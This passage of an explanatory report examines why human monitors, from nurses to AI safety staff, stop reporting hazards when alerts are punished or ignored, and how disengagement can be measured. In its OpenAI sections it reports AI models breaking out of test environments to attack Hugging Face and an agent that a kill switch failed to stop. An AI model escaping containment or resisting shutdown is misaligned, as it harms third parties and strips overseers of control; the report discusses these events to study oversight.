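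That is a little over a third of the studies in each review, but a study could be counted even if only a few participants mentioned fear, so the figure doesn't show how many nurses are afraid. At least three studies appear in both reviews, so the two counts are not independent. Archer and colleagues warn against treating the number of studies that mention a factor as a measure of its importance. Experience or the lack of it came up in 20 of the 24 studies, far more often than fear, and inexperience is hard to separate from fear because new nurses are the most likely to doubt themselves.

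The nurses mostly describe humiliation rather than formal discipline. One in Singapore wanted a senior colleague's support for "when the doctor scolds me". An Australian nurse said colleagues expected to be told off for wasting the emergency team's time, even though the cards they carried listed worry as a good enough reason to call. An American nurse said team members sometimes complained that a call had been unnecessary, and that "once a nurse gets attitude", that nurse doesn't want to call again.

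The American nurse's remark describes punishment in the strict sense, an unpleasant response that makes the next call less likely. But it is one person's account of how colleagues behave. Nearly all the evidence on fear comes from interviews with staff. Counts of each nurse's calls before and after a scolding would be much stronger evidence.

What the recipient objects to also matters. In one American hospital that O'Neill and colleagues cover, doctors shouted at nurses for calling the response team to "my patient". They objected to someone else taking over, so an accurate alert could anger them as easily as a false one, and waiting for more evidence would not have protected the nurse. The nurse who described this added that the doctors had become more receptive since the team's early days.

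Junior staff may also be blamed when their warnings are not escalated. In three of the studies that O'Neill and colleagues reviewed, junior staff described telling a senior colleague that a patient was deteriorating, seeing no escalation, and then taking the blame when the patient got worse. Some junior nurses in Singapore wanted a written record that they had passed on the warning.

Blaming monitors for missed dangers brings the reporting threshold back down. In the example above, if the monitor loses 5 units for staying silent about a real danger, and an alert always averts that blame, the monitor needs to be only 45% sure to report, instead of 73%. However, the monitor also has a reason to report in whatever way leaves the best evidence that they did, which may not be the fastest way to get help to the patient.

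### Whether being ignored is a punishment

Being ignored can itself feel like a social punishment, which makes it harder to distinguish a punished monitor from one whose alerts are simply not acted on. The research on nurses does not clearly separate the two. O'Neill and colleagues grouped negative responses with a complete lack of response, and this combined category appeared in eight of their 18 studies. When a nurse calls and nobody comes, the nurse might conclude that the team is busy or that it considers them a nuisance.

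Jeffery and colleagues' own study found both reactions in six focus groups with 18 midwives and eight midwifery supervisors in the English West Midlands. When midwives reported a worrying score, doctors often asked them to repeat the measurements in an hour. One supervisor said that midwives then worried less about similar scores, reasoning that "the last time I phoned the doctor, he said it was fine". Midwives can learn this from a doctor's answer without feeling hurt by it. But failed attempts to get help also made some midwives expect criticism if they tried again, because colleagues might take another call as a sign that they couldn't cope.

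Being ignored is a punishment when the monitor takes it as a judgment of their competence or standing and reports less for that reason. Often it isn't a punishment in this sense. A security analyst whose report sits unread in a queue with 500 others has little reason to take it personally, but may still decide that the next report isn't worth writing. A polite explanation of why nothing can be done would help a monitor who felt snubbed much more than one who only wanted the hazard fixed.

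### Labels, relationships and careers

Punishments in offices tend to be slower and less visible than a scolding on a ward. Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees whom they had recruited from part-time MBA classes. All but six had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with someone above them. Their fears and beliefs were as follows, and one person could mention several:

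| Reason for silence | Share of the 40 | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Others would label or view them negatively | 30% | 12 |
| It would damage a relationship | 27.5% | 11 |
| It would make no difference | 25% | 10 |
| Retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% | 9 |
| It would upset or harm someone else | 20% | 8 |

The most common fear was being labeled negatively, typically as a "troublemaker" or "complainer". But 13 people mentioned their own inexperience or junior position, more than mentioned any single fear.

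Milliken and colleagues speculate about why being labeled a troublemaker would worry people so much. Once coworkers see someone that way, they may interpret an innocent question as an attempt to cause trouble. They also share less information and cooperate less, so the person's work suffers and promotion becomes less likely. This account implies that punishment can make reporting futile. If recipients come to see a monitor as an alarmist, they will probably act on fewer of that monitor's alerts, and a monitor who then judges reporting to be pointless may be right.

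Only two more interviewees mentioned fear of being labeled than mentioned futility, too small a difference to show that fear matters more. The Finnish survey of incident-reporting software suggested that futility matters more, perhaps because its respondents used a reporting system, while the American interviewees were explaining why they had kept quiet.

The interviewees were also a poor match for monitors. They were fairly young, many worked in finance or consulting, and the concern they most often withheld was about the competence or performance of a boss or colleague. Telling a manager that a colleague is incompetent is more provocative than reporting an odd heart trace. The interviewees are more comparable to monitors who have to tell someone that their own project is dangerous.

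### Learning from what happens to others

Monitors can become passive after seeing or hearing about a colleague's punishment. Several of Milliken and colleagues' interviewees had learned to keep quiet by watching or talking to colleagues. One had seen people get bad assignments after falling out of favour. Another knew of a colleague who had raised the same issue with the boss and been curtly dismissed, and concluded that speaking up would achieve nothing and would look bad.

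Punishment can therefore affect more people than inaction does. Often only the sender knows that an alert was not acted on, but a whole ward may hear a doctor shout. Observers also have to guess the reason, and may not know that the shouting was about something else or that the doctor later apologised. Milliken and colleagues point to research in which frightened people more readily recalled information that fitted their fear, which would lead them to overestimate the danger.

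Some people believe speaking up is risky even though they have never seen anyone suffer for it. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* summarises four studies by the management researchers James Detert and Amy Edmondson. They found that employees sometimes stay silent because speaking up feels out of place, rather than because they are intensely afraid. One of the five beliefs they identified is that speaking up harms a person's career. An employee could bring such a belief from an earlier job, so a team may stay silent even if its manager has never punished anyone. As with futility, employees who stay silent do not test the belief.

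Actual harm seems less common than these fears imply. In England, National Health Service organisations appoint "Freedom to Speak Up" guardians, whom staff can approach with concerns about patient safety, bullying or other problems. According to the National Guardian's Office, 3.9% of the cases brought to guardians involved detriment, meaning that the person reported worse treatment as a result of speaking up. The true risk could be higher, since people who expected the worst may never have approached a guardian, and some may have suffered only after the guardian recorded the case. It could also be lower, since some people may have gone to a guardian because an earlier complaint had already brought them trouble.

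Even a 3.9% risk can deter people if the harm is serious. In the invented example, where an alert otherwise has an expected gain of 2.20 units, silence is the better choice if the harm exceeds about 56 units. Few people would rate a scolding that high, but many would rate losing their job far higher. The risk also looks larger to people who hear about their colleagues' experiences. If someone knows 20 colleagues who have each raised a case, and the cases are independent, there is about a 55% chance that at least one of them suffered for it (1 − 0.961^20 ≈ 0.55).

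### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, the AI company OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Some of their work resembled monitoring. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face that summer. Korbak had also spent months warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, according to a post that appears in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

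*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's original report, which said the three researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said it fired them because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It added that the misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside group, and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns.

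A later Journal article, which Hindustan Times published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes the investigation. On 1 September a news site published claims about the design of OpenAI's model Astra, and within weeks the company was looking for the source of the leak. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the site, and all three researchers deny sharing any outside the company. OpenAI said it had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

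Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake, and reported it immediately. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, without saying what it was. The researchers consider the stated reasons a pretext and say they received no written explanation.

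The public evidence doesn't establish retaliation. All three fired staffers had been outspoken about safety, and OpenAI has not said publicly what information each of them mishandled, so suspicion is understandable. But the investigation followed a reported leak, and staff had been criticising AI companies openly for weeks. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes a post from 11 September in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he could say so. Wang wrote that she was one of 1,386 people who had signed a petition for the US government to pace AI development, a number she guessed was 8% to 10% of all staff at leading AI companies.

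Colleagues could reasonably infer that contacting outside safety groups through unapproved channels is risky, because OpenAI and the researchers agree that it is. They have less reason to infer that raising concerns inside the company is dangerous. Staff who work with outside auditors have more opportunities to break confidentiality rules, and they are often the people who care most about safety. Even a company that enforced its rules fairly might therefore dismiss a disproportionate number of outspoken people.

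Suppose a colleague had thought there was a 10% chance that OpenAI would dismiss people for safety advocacy, and considered these events three times as likely if it would as if it wouldn't. The colleague should now put the chance at 25%. Retaliation is still the less likely explanation, but a 25% chance may be enough to keep someone quiet when their career is at stake.

The lack of detail probably makes this worse. If colleagues knew which rule each researcher had broken, they could follow that rule and continue to raise concerns. Without that knowledge, a cautious person might avoid all contact with auditors, even conversations the company permits. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a legitimate reason to say little. But it could still publish clear rules for talking to auditors, as Korbak has asked.

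The dismissals could therefore act as a punishment for colleagues even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. The evidence that they did is weak. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, but this is second-hand and comes from one side of the dispute. OpenAI has said that it encourages internal criticism and will embed outside assessors in its safety work. If staff see colleagues work closely with those assessors and keep their jobs, some of the fear should fade.

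### Whistleblower protection for AI workers

California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models that took effect in January 2026, protects employees from retaliation for reporting dangers if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have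 dismissed them anyway.

The three researchers may well have held jobs that the law covers, but it is less clear that the law would protect what they did. It does not list outside non-profits among the recipients of protected reports, so it might not protect conversations with an independent auditor. A general warning that AI models are becoming harder to monitor might also not count as reporting a specific and substantial danger.

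Other laws fill some of the gaps. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any kind of job, but mainly for reports of suspected lawbreaking. The EU's AI Act extends EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the act. But much of what worries AI safety staff is legal, and a monitor who reports a dangerous but legal practice may have little protection under either law.

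SB 53 also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal channel, and to send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. The anonymity is meant to reduce fear, and the updates address the sense that reporting is futile by showing the employee whether anyone acted. These laws do little about the fears that nurses describe, because few people could sue over being scolded for a false alert or getting a reputation as a complainer.

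## Persistence, protest and resignation

Some monitors become more active when nobody acts on their alerts. They call again, go to someone more senior, complain, or resign and criticise the organisation from outside. Others keep reporting but suffer because they still care about hazards that remain unfixed.

### Trying harder before giving up

In 1975 the psychologists Camille Wortman and Jack Brehm proposed that people who lose control try harder at first and give up only later. They combined learned helplessness with Brehm's earlier theory of reactance, which holds that people who lose a freedom they thought they had want it back. On their account, someone who expects to control an outcome gets angry and tries harder after early failures. If the failures continue, that person stops expecting control and becomes passive. Someone who never expected control gives up without first trying harder.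 Both the early effort and the later passivity are stronger when the outcome is important to the person.

A new technician who believes that calls save lives will therefore probably respond to a few unanswered calls by calling more, while one whose colleagues have said that the ward never answers will probably give up sooner. Hiroto's experiment with the loud tone offers some support, since students who believed in their own control pressed the useless button about four times as often as those who believed in luck. But the more persistent students later failed to escape the second tone as often as the others did.

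The theory doesn't specify how many failures it takes before people give up, so researchers can make it fit almost any pattern afterwards. It does imply that if the failures go on for long enough, the monitors who cared most should end up the most passive, which is worrying for organisations that rely on dedicated staff.

Anger isn't the only reason to try harder. Suppose a monitor has to decide how many people to tell about an urgent hazard. Fixing it is worth 40 units, each message costs 1 unit, and each recipient independently has the same chance p of acting. The nth message matters only if the other n − 1 recipients all fail to act, so it is worth sending if:

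40 × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) > 1

| Chance that each recipient acts | Messages worth sending | Chance that at least one recipient acts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 99% |
| 40% | 6 | 95% |
| 10% | 14 | 77% |
| 3% | 6 | 17% |
| 2% | 0 | 0% |

As recipients become less reliable, the monitor sends more messages, then fewer, then none. Wortman and Brehm described this pattern, but here it comes from the monitor calculating whether more messages would be futile. An early burst of alerts is therefore weak evidence for reactance. Alerts about minor hazards would be more informative, because if fixing the hazard is worth only 4 units, a second message is never worth sending, whatever the chance of action. A monitor who starts sending several messages about trivial problems is more likely to be acting out of anger than calculation.

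### Nurses who go around an unresponsive doctor

For *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf*, Fitzgerald, Sears and colleagues (2025) interviewed six nurses on the general medical wards of a hospital in Ontario, Canada. When a patient was getting worse, the nurses usually called the patient's doctors, starting with the most junior and working up. If nobody called back in time, or the doctors didn't seem to be listening, the nurses called the rapid response team. One nurse said that if a patient had symptoms and no help was coming, "you would call it quicker".

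Some nurses no longer waited for the doctors to respond. At night the senior doctor was often not in the hospital, and the doctors covering the ward sometimes didn't know the patients and had to consult someone else. One nurse said that staff sometimes decided to "just bypass this" and go straight to the team. These nurses had come to expect little from the doctors but still expected help from the team, which fits a judgement of futility much better than learned helplessness.

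The example from the discussion of futility shows why nurses might switch so readily. In that example, the monitor lost 1 unit by sending an alert, gained 4 if the hazard was fixed, and initially expected an 80% chance of action. Suppose the nurse can also call a rapid response team that always comes, but loses 3 units in effort and awkwardness by doing so. Calling the team has an expected gain of 1 unit. Calling the doctor has an expected gain of 2.20 units at first, 1.00 after three unactioned calls and 0.78 after four, so the nurse switches to the team after the fourth. Without the team, the nurse would have kept calling the doctor until twelve calls had failed. An alternative route can make a monitor give up on an unresponsive recipient sooner. A manager who counted only calls to the doctor might mistake the switch for disengagement.

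Unlike silence, a doctor's explicit instruction to do nothing made it hard for the nurses to call the team, even though the team was just as available. One worried about going behind the doctor's back. Another said that calling would mean claiming that a nurse's skills were better than a physician's assessment. In the example, if overriding the doctor raised the burden of calling the team from 3 units to 5, the nurse would lose 1 unit by calling. Experience seemed to reduce this burden. One nurse said that after 11 years in the job she would overrule the doctors and call, which she would not have done in her first year.

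These interviews are weak evidence. There were only six nurses, the word "quicker" came from one of them, and nobody timed the calls. The lead author also worked on the hospital's rapid response team, and three of the nurses knew this, so they may have spoken more kindly about the team than they would have to a stranger.

Having another way to get a concern acted on probably helps prevent passivity. The South African pharmacists who doubted the national reporting system went directly to doctors, and the English camera operators radioed security guards when the police were busy. But an alternative is not always enough, as the nurses' reluctance to override a doctor shows. It isn't always necessary either, since the South African doctor with the hundreds of incident forms was still filling them in.

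How the second recipient responds may matter more than whether there is one. The Ontario nurses said that the rapid response team supported them, and that being told a call was justified made the next one easier. A team that also ignored them might have made matters worse by suggesting that nobody in the hospital listened. To find out how much having a second recipient matters in itself, researchers would have to compare nurses in hospitals with and without such a team, where the doctors were equally unresponsive.

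### Leaving or speaking up

Monitors who have no one left to alert inside an organisation can still protest or leave. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman described the two main responses to an organisation in decline as voice (complaining to try to change things) and exit (leaving). Loyalty makes members slower to leave and may give them more reason to complain. A credible threat to leave can make a complaint more effective. But if leaving is easy, people may not bother to complain, and those who care most about quality may go first.

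The management researchers Dan Farrell and Caryl Rusbult later studied another response, neglect, in which people stay but let their work slide. Neglect is the closest of these responses to disengagement, and it seems likely among monitors who can't afford to leave and don't dare to complain, like the information systems worker who described going into "a detached mode" after his employer told him to shut up.

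Resignations can also lower a team's average performance without anyone becoming less motivated. Suppose five monitors each catch 90% of hazards and another five each catch 60%, for an average of 75%. If three of the better monitors resign, the average falls to about 69%, even though everyone who remains works as hard as before. If three of the weaker monitors resign instead, the average rises to about 81%. A manager would have to follow the same people over time to know whether anyone had disengaged.

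### Distress in monitors who still care

The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term moral distress in 1984, in a book on nursing ethics. It describes what people feel when they know the right thing to do but institutional constraints make it nearly impossible. A telemetry technician who is sure a patient is in danger but can't get the ward to answer is in this position.

Moral injury is a more lasting harm. In *Examining Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession*, Skeadas, Louie and Roberts (2026) give two definitions from research on veterans. The earlier one, from the Vietnam era, describes a betrayal of what is right by someone with legitimate authority when the stakes are high. The later one, from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, covers doing, failing to prevent, witnessing or learning about acts that violate deeply held moral beliefs, with lasting psychological and social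 effects.

The two definitions suggest different thoughts in a technician whose patient has died after an unanswered call. Under the first, the technician thinks "they let her die", and under the second, "I didn't do enough". The second thought could be painful even if the ward had a good reason for not answering.

Both conditions depend on the monitor continuing to care. Someone who has stopped caring whether patients live may be bored or cynical but has little reason to feel moral distress. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, a distressed monitor still has fitting intentions but lacks causal power. Distress can therefore be a sign that the monitor is still motivated.

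But caring less or looking less closely would relieve the distress, so over time distress may also lead to disengagement. A survey that found high distress among monitors wouldn't show whether they were likely to keep pressing for action or were about to give up.

Skeadas and colleagues apply the concept of moral injury to trust and safety staff, the people at internet companies who deal with harmful content and behaviour. They suggest that it may arise most often when staff see a harm that the company could reduce but chooses to ignore or give low priority, which is very close to having an alert not acted on. They also think burnout and grief may be symptoms of the deeper problem of moral injury.

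Their article is an opinion piece with no new data, and its comparison with veterans relies largely on shared symptoms. Layoffs, disturbing images and long hours could produce similar symptoms even in staff whose warnings are always acted on. Skeadas and colleagues call for more research on whether moral injury occurs in this profession.

### Trust and safety staff who stay

Interviews with trust and safety professionals suggest that a sense of futility and a strong desire to protect others can coexist for years. *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026) analyses interviews with 47 current or former members of the profession. Most were or had been managers or directors, and almost three quarters had at least ten years' experience. By far the most common reason they gave for doing the work was to protect people.

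Many interviewees also said they had responsibility without enough power to act on it. Safety was often a lower priority than other goals, and colleagues sometimes saw the interviewees as obstacles to new products. Interviewees used phrases such as "nothing ever changes" and "spinning our wheels", yet they were often enthusiastic about the same job. One had felt so disillusioned on a Wednesday that he wondered what he was doing there, but said that by the end of the week "you get over it".

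Caring sometimes made it harder to stop. One woman said she could take sick leave when the content became too much, but worried that many more people would see it if she didn't look at it. Others coped by keeping their distance. One man described himself as a "mercenary" paid for his time and not for his emotions. Another interviewee moved from individual cases to policy work in the same field and found that this increased her impact.

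Shulruff and Menking conclude that emotion is an asset in this work because it motivates staff and helps them understand other people. The interviews make this plausible but can't show that emotional staff detect more harm or stay longer. All but two of the 47 still worked in the technology industry, so the sample contains few people who gave up and left. An earlier study that included 64 interviews concluded that trust and safety professionals mainly protect their companies. People also have an obvious reason to describe their own motives as protective.

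The interviews covered the whole job, and the interviewers didn't ask how often a company had acted on each person's warnings. When someone said that nothing ever changes, they could have meant their employer, the internet or human nature. The study is good evidence that people can feel their work is futile and still persist, but it doesn't show that they felt this way because their alerts weren't acted on.

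### A police referral that OpenAI declined

OpenAI staff gave specific warnings or criticisms in three cases. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had described gun violence over several days. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged leaders to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. Police say the same user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, most of them at a school.

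Reports differ on who decided against a referral. The Wall Street Journal writes that OpenAI's leaders did, and The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* also attributes the decision to management. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, writes that the group of employees made the decision, although he cites the Journal's reporting.

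Lawsuits filed in September 2026 allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended a referral, but that the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled them (WYSO, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied this. He said that the head of that team, Chris Lehane, had no part in the decision, that the investigators report to Kwon himself, and that public relations played no role.

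These differences would matter to the employees who wanted a referral. If their colleagues decided, their peers simply disagreed with them. If leaders overruled them after weighing the evidence, that was an ordinary refusal. If the lawsuits are right, people in authority set aside a safety judgement to protect the company's image, which would be much closer to the betrayal in the earlier definition of moral injury.

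In all of these versions of events, people considered the proposed referral and decided against it. OpenAI partly acted on the original warning by banning the account, but the user opened a second one, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack.

In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that the company had not alerted the police because reviewers had not found the credible and imminent planning that its rules then required (O'Leary, 2026). She added that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would now refer the same account to the police. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the failure to alert them.

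The refusal may have been harder to judge at the time than it seems in hindsight. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* describes another case, in which a Texas teenager role-played shooting his classmates and uploaded pictures of himself with a gun and a map of his school. OpenAI's leaders also declined to refer him, and as far as employees know, he has not attacked anyone. The company argued that an unexpected police visit can distress a young person and their family.

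Mint also reports that at a meeting in the summer of 2025, OpenAI's investigators pushed for far more than the usual 15 to 30 referrals a year, while its lawyers argued for more privacy. But it isn't clear whether the meeting came before or after the June decision, so it doesn't show that the investigators kept pushing after that refusal.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports the company's statement that it made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, more than 25 times the earlier rate. The investigators may have found this increase encouraging, but it followed a mass killing for which they may still feel responsible. Kwon said that staff on these teams come to work knowing they may have to make a decision "they'll think about for the rest of their lives".

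### Warnings about model tests

The second case concerns monitoring directly. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, which reproduces a New York Times report, describes emails in which two OpenAI employees warned top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed. In July 2026, months after the warnings, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, among others.

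The headline's word "ignored" is slightly misleading, because the executives read the emails and replied, refusing the request. Their reported reason was the release schedule, whereas in the Tumbler Ridge case the company said the evidence fell short of its threshold. A monitor who hears that the evidence is too weak can look for better evidence, but if the reason is a lack of time, the monitor has less reason to think better evidence would help and more reason to take the alert to someone else.

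OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged that it needed to improve security faster, and said it had slowed some AI development. It is uncertain whether the monitoring the two employees wanted would have prevented the attacks.

The employees evidently had not lost interest, since they later discussed their warnings with reporters without authorisation, which is a risky form of voice. But people can talk to a newspaper about old warnings and still put less effort into looking for new problems.

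### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, OpenAI's safety transparency lead, resigned in October 2026 after more than three years at the company. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises the essay he then published in The Atlantic. Robinson argued that OpenAI fixes safety problems only after they appear, and that AI companies should learn from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering, which plan for failures in advance. He cited the Hugging Face attack and a more recent incident in which a kill switch failed to stop an AI agent.

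He said he should have stayed and fought for a change in thinking, but that the pace of work made this next to impossible, so he chose to press for change from outside. In Hirschman's terms, he used exit to gain a louder voice. He stayed engaged with the problem, but OpenAI lost any warnings he would have given from inside.

The summary of Robinson's essay doesn't describe a specific alert he sent or any answer he received. His case therefore can't be classified as unread, dropped or refused, and it is weaker evidence about alerts that aren't acted on than the other two cases. Tom's Hardware includes no reply from OpenAI to his criticism.

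None of these reports measures how carefully people watched for danger afterwards or how readily they reported it. The employees who wanted to call the police might have become more vigilant after the attack, or stopped arguing for referrals long before it. The accounts also come mostly from litigation, company statements and people who chose to speak, so employees who quietly gave up are unlikely to appear in them.

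Resignations are not evidence of what the staff who stayed think. Robinson's former colleagues might share his view and be trying harder, might have given up, or might think he was wrong. Some staff clearly did speak up without leaving. According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the open letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after their dismissal, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition to pace AI development. If staff speak up less after the dismissals, the reason could be fear rather than indifference.

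## How disengagement is measured

The easiest thing to measure about monitors is how many alerts they send. But the count falls when there are fewer hazards, when monitors stop looking for them, and when monitors see hazards but stop reporting them. Suppose a technician encounters 100 hazards a month, notices 90% of them and reports 90% of those, which makes 81 alerts. Halving the number of hazards, the share noticed or the share reported would each reduce the count to about 40. A manager who sees only the count therefore can't tell whether the ward has become safer or the technician has disengaged.

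A steady count is also hard to interpret. Staff brought 18,113 cases to England's Freedom to Speak Up guardians between April and September 2025, compared with 18,163 a year earlier, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report* (2026). The office takes this as a sign that staff are still willing to raise concerns, but they might have had more concerns and raised a smaller share of them. The office also introduced a new records system that April, and the number of guardians grew over the year. Either change could have affected the count.

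Measuring disengagement requires an independent record of the hazards and some evidence of what the monitor saw and thought. It also requires comparing monitors with their own earlier records at the same point in a shift, because attention fades as a shift goes on.

### Planted test events

A planted test event is a known hazard that someone places in a monitor's stream to check whether the monitor notices and reports it. It avoids two problems with relying on real hazards. In most jobs nobody has a complete list of them, because the ones that monitors miss may never come to light. They can also be very rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* puts the incidence of breast cancer in Australia at about 115 per 100,000 cases. At that rate, someone would have to check roughly 87,000 scans to see 100 cancers.

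*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that many airports routinely use to add pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the scans of some of the bags that security officers inspect. Many countries require it, and airports also use it to identify officers who miss too many of these images.

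Some of the fake images look unrealistic, so an officer might learn to spot them without looking hard for real weapons. Even when the fakes are convincing, a monitor who thinks real alerts are pointless has a new reason to report everything suspicious if they could lose their job for missing a fake. They would seem engaged during the tests but might stop reporting once the tests ended.

If a message immediately congratulates the monitor for reporting a planted event, fake hazards get a better response than real ones, and this alone might raise motivation. If nothing happens, the test adds another alert that was not acted on. Researchers also have to warn the recipient about the planted event, or a nurse might leave a sick patient to respond to a fake emergency.

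Testing a monitor with only a few planted hazards can easily mislead. With ten planted hazards, a monitor who catches 90% of hazards in the long run has a 7% chance of catching seven or fewer, and one who catches only 60% has a 17% chance of catching eight or more. Planting more hazards makes the estimate more precise, but it also makes hazards seem more common than they are, which can change how readily people report them.

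### Finding where a hazard was lost

A monitor may miss a test event by failing to look, failing to recognise the danger or deciding not to report it, and eye tracking can help show which happened. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tracked the gaze of 31 airport security officers as they inspected 128 images of bags, half of which contained a prohibited item. An expert had outlined each item. An officer who never looked inside the outline had failed to find the item, whereas one who looked and still passed the bag had made the wrong decision. Instructing officers to reject bags more readily affected their decisions rather than their searching.

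If monitors are similar, a technician who is only reluctant to call the ward would probably still look at the odd heart traces, while one who has stopped watching probably would not. But people can look at something without taking it in. Logs of clicks and scrolling have the same weakness. The people who overlooked a hidden defect in an AI agent's work would have seemed diligent in such logs.

People may also miss signs of a problem because of how the display presents them. Gaube and colleagues distinguish whether these signs are accessible and timely from whether the overseer can detect them. They list poor motivation among the things that can impair detection. If a software update has moved a trace to a hidden tab, a technician who never looks at it isn't necessarily disengaged.

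Response times are easy to collect, but a slow response has many possible causes. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people responded more slowly to rare targets and missed more of them, so a monitor might slow down just because hazards have become rarer. Dividing the response time into stages helps narrow down the cause. If a technician opens a trace five seconds after the alarm but takes another two minutes to telephone the ward, the delay comes from judging the trace or hesitating to call, not from inattention to the alarm.

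The most direct way to separate judging from reporting is to ask monitors for a private rating before they decide whether to report. A technician might rate each event from 1 (certainly harmless) to 5 (certainly dangerous). If the technician fails to report 40 hazards but rated 30 of them 4 or 5, the technician evidently recognised most of them and kept quiet. If the technician rated all 40 of them 1 or 2, the problem lies in watching or judging. Managers shouldn't see individual ratings, since few people would record that they suspected danger and did nothing. Rating events also takes effort, and a thoroughly disengaged monitor may just click 3 every time.

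### Calculating sensitivity and the reporting threshold

Researchers calculate sensitivity (d') and the reporting threshold (c) from two rates. The hit rate is the share of dangerous events that the monitor reports. The false-alarm rate, as psychologists call it, is the share of harmless events that the monitor reports. The formulas are:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

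The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. In this model, every event gives the monitor some amount of evidence of danger. These amounts form one bell curve for harmless events and another, higher on the scale, for dangerous events. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The monitor reports anything above a cut-off, and c is how far that cut-off lies above the midpoint between the centres.

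Two hypothetical monitors, Ana and Ben, each see 100 hazards and 1,000 harmless events a month. They start with the same reporting record. A year later, each reports only 60 of the 100 hazards, but Ana also reports far fewer harmless events.

| | Both at first | Ana a year later | Ben a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards reported | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Harmless events reported | 100 | 10 | 100 |
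| Total alerts | 190 | 70 | 160 |
| Events judged correctly | 90% | 95% | 87% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 2.56 | 2.58 | 1.53 |
| Reporting threshold (c) | 0 | 1.04 | 0.51 |

Ana and Ben now each miss 40 hazards a month instead of 10. Ana can still tell danger from harmless events as well as before, but she requires much more evidence before she reports. Ben has become worse at telling them apart. A manager who counted alerts would worry more about Ana, whose alerts have fallen by 63%, than about Ben, whose alerts have fallen by 16%. If the manager looked at overall accuracy instead, Ana would seem to have improved. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) raises a similar concern about research on AI advice, where accuracy measures can hide a change in how much evidence people require.

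Ben still reports 10% of harmless events, so his threshold hasn't moved relative to them. His c is higher too, but only because dangerous events now look more like harmless ones to him, which lowers the midpoint that c is measured from.

Readers also need to check what counts as a hit, because the same c could reflect scepticism towards the AI in one study and deference in another. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice from an AI as a hit, so someone with a high c is hard to persuade. For a monitor who reports an AI's errors, a high c means raising few objections.

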